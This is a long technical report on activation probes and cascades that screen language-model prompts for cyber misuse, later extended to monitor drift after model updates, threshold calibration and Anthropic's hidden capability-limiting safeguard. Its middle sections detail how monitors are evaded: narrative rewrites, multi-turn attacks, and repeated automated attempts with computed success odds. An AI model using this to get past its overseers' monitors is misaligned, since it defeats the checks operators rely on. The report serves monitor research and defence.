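| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
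| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Probe trained with rolling means, run with MultiMax | 0.5% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 1.73% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
| Selected probe (rolling means) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
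| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 3.71% |
| Averaged linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Probe trained with attention, run with MultiMax | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 21.93% |

The averaged linear probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks and the attention probe missed 87.88%. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed 3.03%, but it raised false alarms on 1.23% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the linear probe and none for the attention probe. On short attacks, the selected probe and the attention probe differed by less than two percentage points, so almost all of the improvement is on long attacks.

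(Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes "overtrigger" on long text. Their own figures point the other way, since the attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the harmful ones.)

The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test of 231 prompts. The linear probe would then have missed 229 prompts, the attention probe 203 and the selected probe 7, and those differences are too large to be due to chance. But Flash's 6.06% would be 14 missed prompts, so the selected probe's lead over Flash on this test could be due to chance.

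A monitor can easily catch long attacks if it flags a large share of all inputs. The last probe in the table missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The moving-average probe, which did well in Anthropic's 2025 study, missed only 1.73% of long attacks but flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

This result isn't strong evidence against linear probes in general, because Google had tuned its training for much larger probes. On public data sets with Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, Google's linear probe scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Logistic regression, a similarly simple method, scored about 0.95. A better-trained linear probe might have narrowed the gap.

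The selected probe's false positive rate on ordinary short prompts was 0.7%, or 7,000 per million. Anthropic's cascade refused about 500 exchanges per million on real traffic. The two tests used different traffic, but Google would probably want a stricter threshold or a second check before blocking anyone based on the probe alone.

#### A design found by a program

Google also used an automated system, AlphaEvolve, to search for better probes. It has a language model rewrite a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score well. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at MultiMax by itself. AlphaEvolve's final design uses each head's lowest score as well as its highest.

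The AlphaEvolve probe and the selected probe were statistically indistinguishable. When the researchers resampled their training runs, each beat the other about half the time. The selected probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time.

Google trained the AlphaEvolve probe only on short prompts, but the scores that guided the search included results on long ones. The probe's success is therefore weaker evidence that a probe can learn to handle long text from short examples alone.

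### Training on long prompts directly

Poor performance on long prompts can be fixed by training on them. With long examples in its training set, the attention probe missed only 1.34% of long attacks and had a lower total error than any of the new designs, but the training cost 22 times as much.

Long prompts require moving a lot of data. With activations the size of Llama-3-8B's, those from one layer for a 900,000-token prompt would fill about 7.4 GB. The full set of long examples didn't fit in the memory of Google's processors, so the researchers had to load it in pieces and write special software to do so efficiently.

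Probes are small, so a company of Google's size could presumably handle the extra training computation once. That computation becomes an obstacle when Google compares thousands of designs, as it did with AlphaEvolve, or has to retrain its probes for each new model. The new designs reach similar accuracy without the extra computation, so they are most useful during development.

Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk for short prompts, so that researchers can try a new probe without rerunning Gemini. Anthropic's researchers advise recomputing activations each time, because their probes read every layer and the files would be many times larger. Saved activations can reveal the prompts that produced them, but Google had removed personal details from the user traffic in its data sets.

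### Deferring the uncertain cases

Like Anthropic, Google combined its probe with a language model in a two-stage cascade. Anthropic's probe passes on whatever looks suspicious. Google's cascade has two thresholds, and the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high:

$$\text{decision}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f(x) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f(x) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

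Suppose $\tau_1$ is −2 and $\tau_2$ is 3. A request for a cake recipe scores −6, so the probe allows it. An explicit demand for ransomware scores 5, so the probe flags it. Neither request needs a further check. A student's question about how attackers exploit a database scores 0.5, which is between the two thresholds, so Flash classifies it instead.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers imagined starting with Flash judging every prompt. They sorted the prompts by probe score and then handed them over to the probe from both ends, the lowest as harmless and the highest as harmful. If the probe takes over the $k_L$ lowest and the $k_R$ highest, the error changes by

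$$\Delta = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{lowest } k_L} \left(\ell_i^{\text{harmless}} - \ell_i^{\text{Flash}}\right) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{highest } k_R} \left(\ell_i^{\text{harmful}} - \ell_i^{\text{Flash}}\right)$$

where each $\ell_i$ is the penalty for that verdict on prompt $i$, and is zero if the verdict is right. A term is negative whenever the probe is right and Flash is wrong. The cascade can therefore be cheaper and more accurate than Flash alone, provided the probe makes fewer costly mistakes than Flash on the prompts it is sure about.

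In tests, the cascade had its lowest error when it deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash, and that error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the deferred prompts.

The cascade's exact saving is less clear. Kramár and colleagues put its cost at "roughly 1/50th" of running Flash on everything. If all prompts cost the same, deferring 8% of them would bring the cost to about 1/12th. An appendix gives a deferral rate of about 3% for the same cascade, which would bring it to about 1/33rd. The 1/50th figure may describe a cheaper setting that still beat Flash, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average. All three figures imply a saving of more than 90%.

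The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and the researchers identified the best setting from results on the test data, which tends to overstate its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro costs more than Flash but was no better as the second stage at any level of spending.

Attackers can exploit the lower threshold in the same way as in Anthropic's cascade. The upper threshold creates a separate risk for legitimate users, because if the probe wrongly scores a harmless request above it, no second check corrects the error.

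### Whether probes beat language models

Kramár and colleagues write in their discussion of the results that the rolling-means probe run with MultiMax "outperforms all LLMs", and the claim remains in the latest version of the paper. But in their table, Flash (2.04%) and Pro (2.21%) had lower total error than that probe (2.50%) and the selected probe (2.64%). Of the three language models, only Flash Lite did worse than the probes. The introduction more accurately calls the best probes "comparable" to Flash and Pro.

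The claim may be left over from an earlier draft. The researchers originally gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5, and they report the results under those weights in an appendix. There the selected probe's total error was 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. (The probe that the sentence names had 0.95%, just behind Pro.)

The ranking thus depends on how much a missed attack matters. A probe produces a score, so its operator can move the threshold to suit the weights. Under the original weights, the selected probe raised fewer false alarms but missed 16.71% of short attacks, about twice as many as before. The language models in this study answered yes or no, so their mistakes stayed the same whatever the weights. Rewriting their instructions didn't help much either, because the eight other prompts only traded false alarms against missed attacks.

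A single total also hides differences that matter to users. Flash has the better total, but it flagged 14.09% of harmless short questions about security, compared with 6.71% for the selected probe, so the probe would interrupt security professionals less often. For a company that screens all its traffic, cost probably matters more than these differences, and the probe is much cheaper.

### Attacks that try to evade the monitor

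The researchers also tested the monitors on short attack requests disguised in two ways. Most of the monitors in the table below caught requests modified with publicly known jailbreaks at least as well as the plain requests. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as part of a story or other narrative, every monitor in the table missed more than twice as many as it had when the requests were plain.

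| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.74% | 20.65% | 13.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.64% | 33.87% | 20.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.64% | 41.76% | 27.41% |
| Probe trained with rolling means, run with MultiMax | 3.58% | 22.97% | 22.01% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 11.28% | 27.61% | 32.05% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 3.33% | 35.50% | 29.34% |
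| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% | 26.25% |
| Averaged linear probe | 70.48% | 47.56% | 63.32% |

The selected probe handled known jailbreaks better than any of the language models but missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks, twice as many as Flash. The probe's ten-token window may be the cause, though this is only a guess. Known jailbreaks often add odd strings of text to a request but leave the request itself in place, so the probe can detect it within a single window. A rewritten attack may have no such passage. However, the attention probe, which has no window, did about as badly on the rewritten attacks.

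A rewrite can accidentally turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which a monitor would be right to let through. To rule this out, the researchers had another model compare Gemini's response to the rewritten request with the response that a private version of Gemini, without safety training, gave to the original. An attack counted as successful only if the first response was at least as harmful as the second.

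The researchers call this test "adaptive", but its final version gave the attacking model one attempt and no feedback. They had first tried up to ten rounds in which the attacker learned whether it had evaded the monitor and whether Gemini had complied. This did no better than repeating the first step independently. If $M$ of $N$ first attempts at a request succeed, the chance of at least one success in $T$ independent attempts is

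$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{N}\right)^T$$

AlphaEvolve improved the attacker's instructions and raised its success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%. If all requests were equally vulnerable, at least one of five attempts would succeed 78% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others, but an attacker who keeps trying still has much better odds than the table shows. The attacker in these tests was an older language model following fixed instructions. Skilled people, or the stronger models of late 2026, would probably do better.

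Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible. Better probe design could largely solve the problem of long prompts, but deliberate evasion remains unsolved. Google therefore can't rely on the probe alone, and the researchers recommend combining it with measures aimed at users' accounts.

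### Probes in Google's products

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the "successful deployment" of cyber-misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and they credit a Google team called Gemini Introspection with adding the probes. The paper doesn't specify which products use the probes, how the deployed probes are designed, what thresholds they use, or what happens to a prompt after a probe flags it. The error rates in the tables are for research versions built for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the deployed probes may perform differently.

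Google's reasons for wanting such safeguards are better documented. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published two months before the paper, Google explains that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level and kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

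Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers safeguards that work during inference, how much misuse they catch, and how well they resist jailbreaks, with separate results for cybersecurity. The direct public evidence that Google uses activation probes still comes from the January paper.

According to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* guide, businesses that build on Gemini also have filters they can't change, content filters with thresholds they can set, and an option to have Gemini itself check text for subtler problems. That option resembles the second stage of the cascade, except that the customer decides what Gemini looks for.

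For security professionals, Google has begun to rely on who the user is as well as what the prompt contains. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first offered the model to a selected group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Vetted defenders get the model without its usual guardrails, much as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos. This spares them the false alarms any monitor would raise on their work, but it makes the vetting and the security of their accounts part of the safeguard.

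## How activation monitors fail after deployment

Developers fit a probe to one version of a model and choose the probe's alarm threshold using one collection of text. After launch, the operator may fine-tune or compress the model, and users send text unlike anything in that collection. The probe keeps producing scores, so an operator who doesn't retest it may not notice that the scores have become unreliable.

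### Why an update can mislead a probe

A linear probe measures how far an activation lies in one particular direction. If an update changes a prompt's activation from $h$ to $h'$, the score changes by

$$z' - z = w \cdot (h' - h)$$

If every score rises by the same amount, the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the old threshold causes more false alarms. If harmful and harmless prompts shift by different amounts along the probe's direction, the ranking can also become less accurate.

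An update to a model can make a probe less accurate without destroying the information the probe was trained to detect. In an invented model whose activations have only two numbers, harmful prompts centre on (2, 0) and harmless ones on (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe reads only the first number, where the centres are 4 apart. An update then rotates all the activations by 60 degrees, which moves the centres to about (1, 1.7) and (−1, −1.7). The centres are still 4 apart overall, but only 2 apart in the first number. The probe's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, falls from 99.8% to 92.1%. Guessing would give 50%. A new probe trained after the update would get back to 99.8%.

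How far activations shift depends on the kind of update. Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers in fewer bits, and is meant to leave its answers unchanged. Fine-tuning is meant to change the answers, so it can shift the activations much further. If a completely different model replaces the old one, its activation vectors may have a different length, and positions in the old and new vectors don't correspond.

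### Twelve updates and four monitors

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged to updated copies. The probes were designed to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish requests a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them. The high-stakes examples were synthetic.

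Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, three of them tested only on Qwen. Six used an adapter trained for general instruction-following, safety or the removal of personal information, either attached while the model ran or merged into its weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on an already quantized model. With six layers and five training samples for each probe, this gave 2,520 combinations. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large loss and considered a probe unusable if its AUC was below 0.70.

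| Update | Median change in AUC | Large losses | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adapter attached while running | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
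| Adapter trained on a compressed model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Attached and merged adapters did almost identical damage, so the cause is the change to the model's computation, not the way the engine serves it. The type of monitor mattered nearly as much as the type of update:

| Monitor | Median AUC before the update | Large losses | Unusable probes | Median change in detection at a 1% false positive rate |
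|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

These rates are averages over all the updates, including the nearly harmless ones. Quantization accounted for only 16 of the 768 large losses, so fine-tuning must have caused a large loss in at least 82% of the personal-information tests that involved it. The personal-information probes started out weakest and therefore closest to the 0.70 limit. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates were also designed to change how the model handles personal information. If the insurer trained its assistant to strip customers' details from letters, the probe for those details would be the first to recheck.

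AUC can understate the damage, as the high-stakes row shows. The median AUC fell by only 0.014, but at a 1% false positive rate, the share of cases the probes caught fell by 11.7 percentage points. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use.

The good result for refusal probes may not hold for other training data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, October 2026) repeated part of the test with prompts from the same collection. Fine-tuning on 256 or 512 refusal examples lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 0.05 to 0.10 on average, including on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Duan tested.

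Fine-tuning doesn't always degrade probes. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for a text's authorship transferred between base models and their fully trained versions with little loss. Those probes read activations within the text, whereas Duan's read the last token of the prompt. *Represented but misread* also found larger changes at positions after the text, which may explain part of the difference.

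### Predicting and repairing the damage

An operator with many probes and frequent updates may not have time to retest everything. Duan therefore trained programs to predict each loss from facts available before the retest, such as the type of update, the layer, and how clearly the probe originally separated the two groups. Duan scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

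For a family of updates absent from the training data, the best program scored 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a table of average past losses. It barely beat the table on an unseen model, scoring 0.67 against 0.64, though with only two models there was little to learn from. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, the program found up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than simpler ways of choosing. It is therefore useful for deciding which probes to test first, but those with a low predicted loss still need testing.

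The cheapest repair doesn't need labelled examples. The operator runs the old and updated models on the same ordinary prompts and fits a map $A$ that converts new activations into approximations of the old ones. The original probe then scores the converted activations:

$$z = w \cdot (A h') + b$$

In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this realignment repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. But the actual recovery was much better than that:

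| Repair | What it needs | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Realignment, personal information | Unlabelled prompts and both models | AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, against 0.855 originally |
| Realignment, harmful requests | Unlabelled prompts and both models | AUC of 0.954 to 0.958, against 0.951 originally |
| Retraining the probe | Labelled examples | A median of 98% of the loss, in 42 separate tests |
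| Rescaling the scores | Labelled examples | No figure reported |
| A new classifier on a few labels | A few labelled examples | No figure reported |

Duan gives no recovery figures for the last two because realignment was always enough. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling that preserves the order can't raise it. A restored AUC therefore doesn't prove that the old alarm threshold is right again, and the operator still has to check it.

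Realignment also requires access to the old model and a separate map for each update and layer. A company serving thousands of customers' adapters would have to manage thousands of maps. Both models in the benchmark are small by current standards, and its probes are simpler than those Anthropic and Google developed, so the exact loss rates may not carry over to commercial systems.

### Moving a probe to a different model

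Ordinary probes performed no better than chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same activation length. Their solution is to describe each activation by its relation to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They join a model's activations from all layers into one vector $g(x)$ and compute its angle to the vector of each anchor $a_i$:

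$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\| \, \|g(a_i)\|}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 angles in the same order, whatever its size, so a probe trained on one model's angles can work on another's. This requires running the anchors through the new model once, but no new labels.

The table gives the AUC for three tasks. For the middle column, the researchers chose the most transferable probe from a pool of models and applied it to a model whose labels they hadn't used. The last column is for GPT-OSS-20B, which was not in that pool.

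| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Moved within the pool | Moved to GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.669 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.524 |

A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.787 on the maths task, so its activations contained the relevant information, but the transferred probe couldn't use it. The BeaverTails result for that model is uncertain because newer models gave very few unsafe answers. Transfer also worked poorly for models that were bad at the task. A probe for correct answers to general-knowledge questions transferred well from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one, but transfer in the other direction failed.

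The anchors also helped when the same model was fine-tuned. In the refusal tests on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning reduced the AUC of anchored probes by at most 0.012 on average, compared with 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes.

A month later, Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, reported better results from a simpler method. They ran two models on 600 unlabelled sentences, found the rotation that best aligned the models' activations, and applied it to the probe. Across 30 pairs of models and four tasks, their method had a median AUC advantage of 0.11 to 0.19 over that of Bakker and Louizos, depending on the type of probe. More flexible maps reproduced the activations more closely but transferred the probes less well, so an operator can't choose a map by its fit alone.

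Rotation works best when the correct label depends only on the prompt. One probe predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, and its AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 when it was moved to a new model. Models often react differently to the same prompt, so labels from the old model are partly wrong for the new one.

Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe when the original training texts are still available. On their four main tasks, a transferred probe did only about as well as one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model. Transfer is therefore most useful when the original texts are confidential, belong to another company or no longer exist.

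### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

A probe with a high AUC can make a poor alarm even if the model never changes. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors under a false-alarm budget fixed in advance.

The usual way to set a threshold is to score some harmless examples and place it near the top of their range. With few examples, the highest score may be unusually low by chance. Suppose the budget is 10%, and consider the score that exactly 10% of all harmless cases exceed. The highest of $m$ independent examples falls below that score only if all $m$ do, which has a probability of $0.9^m$. Gao allowed a 5% chance of this error, so for a budget $\alpha$,

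$$(1 - \alpha)^m \le 0.05$$

The method needs at least 29 harmless examples to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm budget, and 59 for a 5% budget. With more examples, it can set a lower threshold and catch more attacks. For instance, with 100 examples and a 10% budget, it sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score.

In a test of web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent groups of harmless tasks. The chance of error would have been $0.9^{23}$, or 8.9%, which was too high for the method to set a threshold. The probe's AUC of 0.874 would still look respectable in a table of results. Without a threshold, the monitor could not raise any alarms, so recording a 0% false positive rate would have wrongly suggested that it worked perfectly.

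#### When 10% became 18.67%

Another test used AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which an agent reads a document or message containing a planted instruction. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Gao set the threshold using 100 harmless cases and calculated, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate would be at most 8.9%. On new cases, the probe falsely flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.67%) and caught 20 of 38 harmful ones.

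The calculation assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If they had, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%, so the two groups almost certainly differed. Gao's comparison monitor, which used only the visible text, had a slightly higher false-alarm rate of 20%. The mismatch is therefore a problem for monitors in general, not just those that use activations.

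A second probe on the same tasks had an AUC of 0.92, measured over individual attempts. It caught none of the 38 harmful cases with a 5% budget and four with a 10% budget. These detection rates are rough because the sample had two fewer harmful cases than the minimum Gao had set, but a larger sample would be very unlikely to show that the probe is useful at the 5% budget.

A probe's measured false alarm rate also depends on whether operators count per attempt or per case. Each AgentDojo case included ten attempts by the agent, and Gao counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggered the probe. If the attempts are independent, a 5% chance of a false alarm on each one gives about a 40% chance of at least one in ten. An operator who tests a probe on single messages could badly underestimate how often it interrupts a long task.

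#### Thresholds set on the wrong text

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar mismatch with ordinary chatbot traffic. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of harmless instructions. On two collections of real users' prompts, a linear probe then flagged 12–26% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5% or less, but detection of known jailbreaks fell from 77–95% to 40–71%.

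Alpman and Altun used unsuitable harmless text to set a threshold intended to give a 5% false alarm rate. The actual rate was 31% for probes moved from another model and 27% for probes trained on the model itself, so moving the probes caused little of the increase. With suitable text, both kinds had false alarm rates close to 5%, and the moved probes still caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for probes trained on the model itself.

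An operator could instead let the threshold adjust itself to keep the alarm rate constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026), a study of monitoring in general, shows that a threshold which adapts to harmless changes in traffic also adapts to a slow increase in harmful traffic. The alarm rate then stays exactly on target while the monitor misses more and more harmful traffic. Regular checks on labelled examples would reveal these misses.

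### The cost of reading activations

Reading activations takes very little time. Gao found that capturing one layer's activations in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caused no measurable delay for a single request and increased latency by 0.067% for a batch of eight. The captured data took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on text length.

These figures cover only the capture. They exclude the probe's own calculation, the separate 14-billion-weight model that Gao's text-based monitor used, the time people spend reviewing alarms, and the work lost when a monitor blocks a legitimate task. For a service with many false alarms, the last two could easily cost more than all the computing.

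On a busy server, a monitoring program must also keep track of which data belongs to which customer. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes this problem for vLLM, which combines tokens from many requests into one table of numbers and changes the arrangement at every step. The program must work out each time which row belongs to which customer, since a mistake could block the wrong person's answer. If the engine waits for a slow probe, every request in the batch waits too, but if it doesn't, the model may write a few more tokens before the block takes effect. Khatri's company makes software for this purpose, but the difficulty follows from the way vLLM processes requests.

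With careful engineering, even a large number of probes can run with little loss of throughput. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 small probes at once inside vLLM and kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput. Each probe is a short logical rule that uses about four features of the activations, so the result doesn't show that 1,000 larger probes would reduce throughput as little.

### What defenders can do

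Attackers who can optimise their prompts against a monitor can often defeat it, and testers found successful attacks on the monitors for both Claude and Gemini. Defenders therefore have to plan for some attacks to succeed and to change the monitor regularly.

The most direct response to a new attack or an updated model is to retrain the monitor. But adding examples of one attack can make the monitor worse at detecting others. Tehabsim and colleagues studied a detector that compares each prompt with a reference set. They replaced some of the harmful examples in that set with examples of one type of jailbreak. On Llama-3, detection of that type rose from almost nothing to 100%, while average detection of eleven other types fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, even detection of the targeted type fell, and the average for the others dropped from 47% to 10%. Defenders therefore need to rerun all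 their tests after each change, not just the one for the targeted attack.

Another response is to combine monitors that make different mistakes, as Anthropic does with its probe and text classifier. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 study by Patel and Wang, found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. If two monitors each miss 20% of attacks independently, 4% get past both. But if either one can raise the alarm, their false alarms also add up, so a fair comparison between the pair and a single monitor uses the same overall false-alarm rate for both.

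Gao compared a text-based monitor, a probe, and the two together. On high-stakes messages with a 5% budget, the text monitor caught 38% of cases, the probe 50%, and the combination 64%. With a 10% budget, the combination's lead over the text monitor was small enough to be chance, and on AgentDojo the combination did no better than the text monitor. Updating the main model also can't make a text classifier's classification of a prompt out of date, so after an update an operator could rely on it more heavily until the probe has passed a new test.

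Defenders can also make it harder for attackers to learn from repeated attempts. A service can hide the monitor's score, avoid specifying which part of a prompt caused a block, and restrict accounts that trigger many alarms. There is little public evidence of how much each measure helps. Knowing the verdict didn't help the automated attacker in Google's tests, so limiting the number of attempts would matter more against such an attacker than hiding the verdict. That limit works only if the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

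## The invisible safeguards in Claude Fable 5

The monitors for Claude and Gemini read activations and do not affect the answer unless they raise an alarm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added a safeguard that could weaken an answer as the model produced it, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card. It apologised the next day and replaced the safeguard with one that users can see.

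### What the original card disclosed

The safeguard covered requests for help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training on many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable itself would answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry would instead go to an older model, and the user would see a notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description at length.

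Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of requests affected could have been much higher. For example, if all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, each sending ten times as many requests as a typical customer, those organisations would send about 1% of all traffic and the safeguard would weaken 3% of their answers. If each sent only a typical number of requests, it would weaken 30%.

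Some press coverage misdescribed the measure. TechBriefly (2026) and WinBuzzer (2026) reported that it targeted distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), but the original card listed distillation among the visible safeguards. Fortune (2026) and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described a silent switch to a weaker model, although the card had ruled this out. Engadget also reported that Anthropic hadn't documented the restriction.

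The card doesn't establish which method Anthropic used for which request. It introduces the three methods with "such as", so Anthropic may have used any of them, a combination, or something else. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* reported that Fable was silently changing the prompt, which is possible but goes beyond the evidence.

### How a steering vector changes an answer

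A steering vector is a list of numbers that an operator adds to a model's activations while the model is working. Suppose the insurer wants its assistant to write more formal letters. A developer can run a set of formal letters $A$ and a set of casual letters $B$ through the model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

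When the assistant later writes a letter, the serving engine adds this vector at the same layer for each token:

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha v$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value makes the letters more casual. If it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

In an invented example, a model is about to write the first word of a letter. It gives "Hi" a score of 2 and "Dear" a score of 1, and every other word has a negligible probability, so it picks "Hi" with a probability of 73%. If steering lowers the score for "Hi" by 1 and raises the score for "Dear" by 1, the probability of "Dear" becomes 73%, although the customer's prompt and the model's weights haven't changed. In a real model, later layers transform the added vector before it affects the choice of words, so developers have to measure its effect.

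The other two methods in the card act at different points:

| Method | What the operator changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt modification | The text the model reads, for example by adding an instruction | The weights and the way the model processes text |
| Steering vector | The activations at one or more layers | The prompt and the weights |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | The weights in use, usually by attaching a small trained adapter | The prompt and the original weights |

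The model reads an added instruction as ordinary text and may mention it in its answer. An adapter, like steering, changes the model's computation without adding text, but its effect depends more closely on the input. The most common kind replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + PQ$, where $P$ and $Q$ are thin matrices fitted to training examples. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 adds 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as the original. A steering vector for the same layer has only 4,096 numbers, and the simplest form of steering adds the same vector at every token.

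Steering also affects the KV cache. Leaving aside the rescaling that real layers apply, the next layer computes its key from the altered activation:

$$k'_t = W_k (h_t + \alpha v) = k_t + \alpha W_k v$$

The engine stores this altered key, so the influence remains even if the operator stops adding the vector partway through the answer. An operator who steers only some requests therefore has to keep their cached state separate from that of other requests, as it must with requests that use different adapters. Steering, like fine-tuning, can also shift an activation probe's scores, so the operator has to recheck the alarm threshold.

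In the revised card, Anthropic describes the first version of the safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which fits steering or an adapter better than a changed prompt, though it could also describe a changed prompt. It was evidently difficult to make the model worse at one kind of work without disrupting its reasoning. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which led to apparent distress in the model, so Anthropic tracked signs of distress as it developed the safeguard further. The version it launched didn't increase those signs.

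### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up AI development in general, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most likely to ignore those terms. According to thezvi, Anthropic later clarified that the main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom contract terms and account bans are almost useless.

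Anthropic gave a separate justification for hiding the restriction, but only when it reversed course. Users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice disappears, so the classifier has to cover many rewordings and flags more harmless requests. Anthropic argued that it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives, because users would have no notice to test against.

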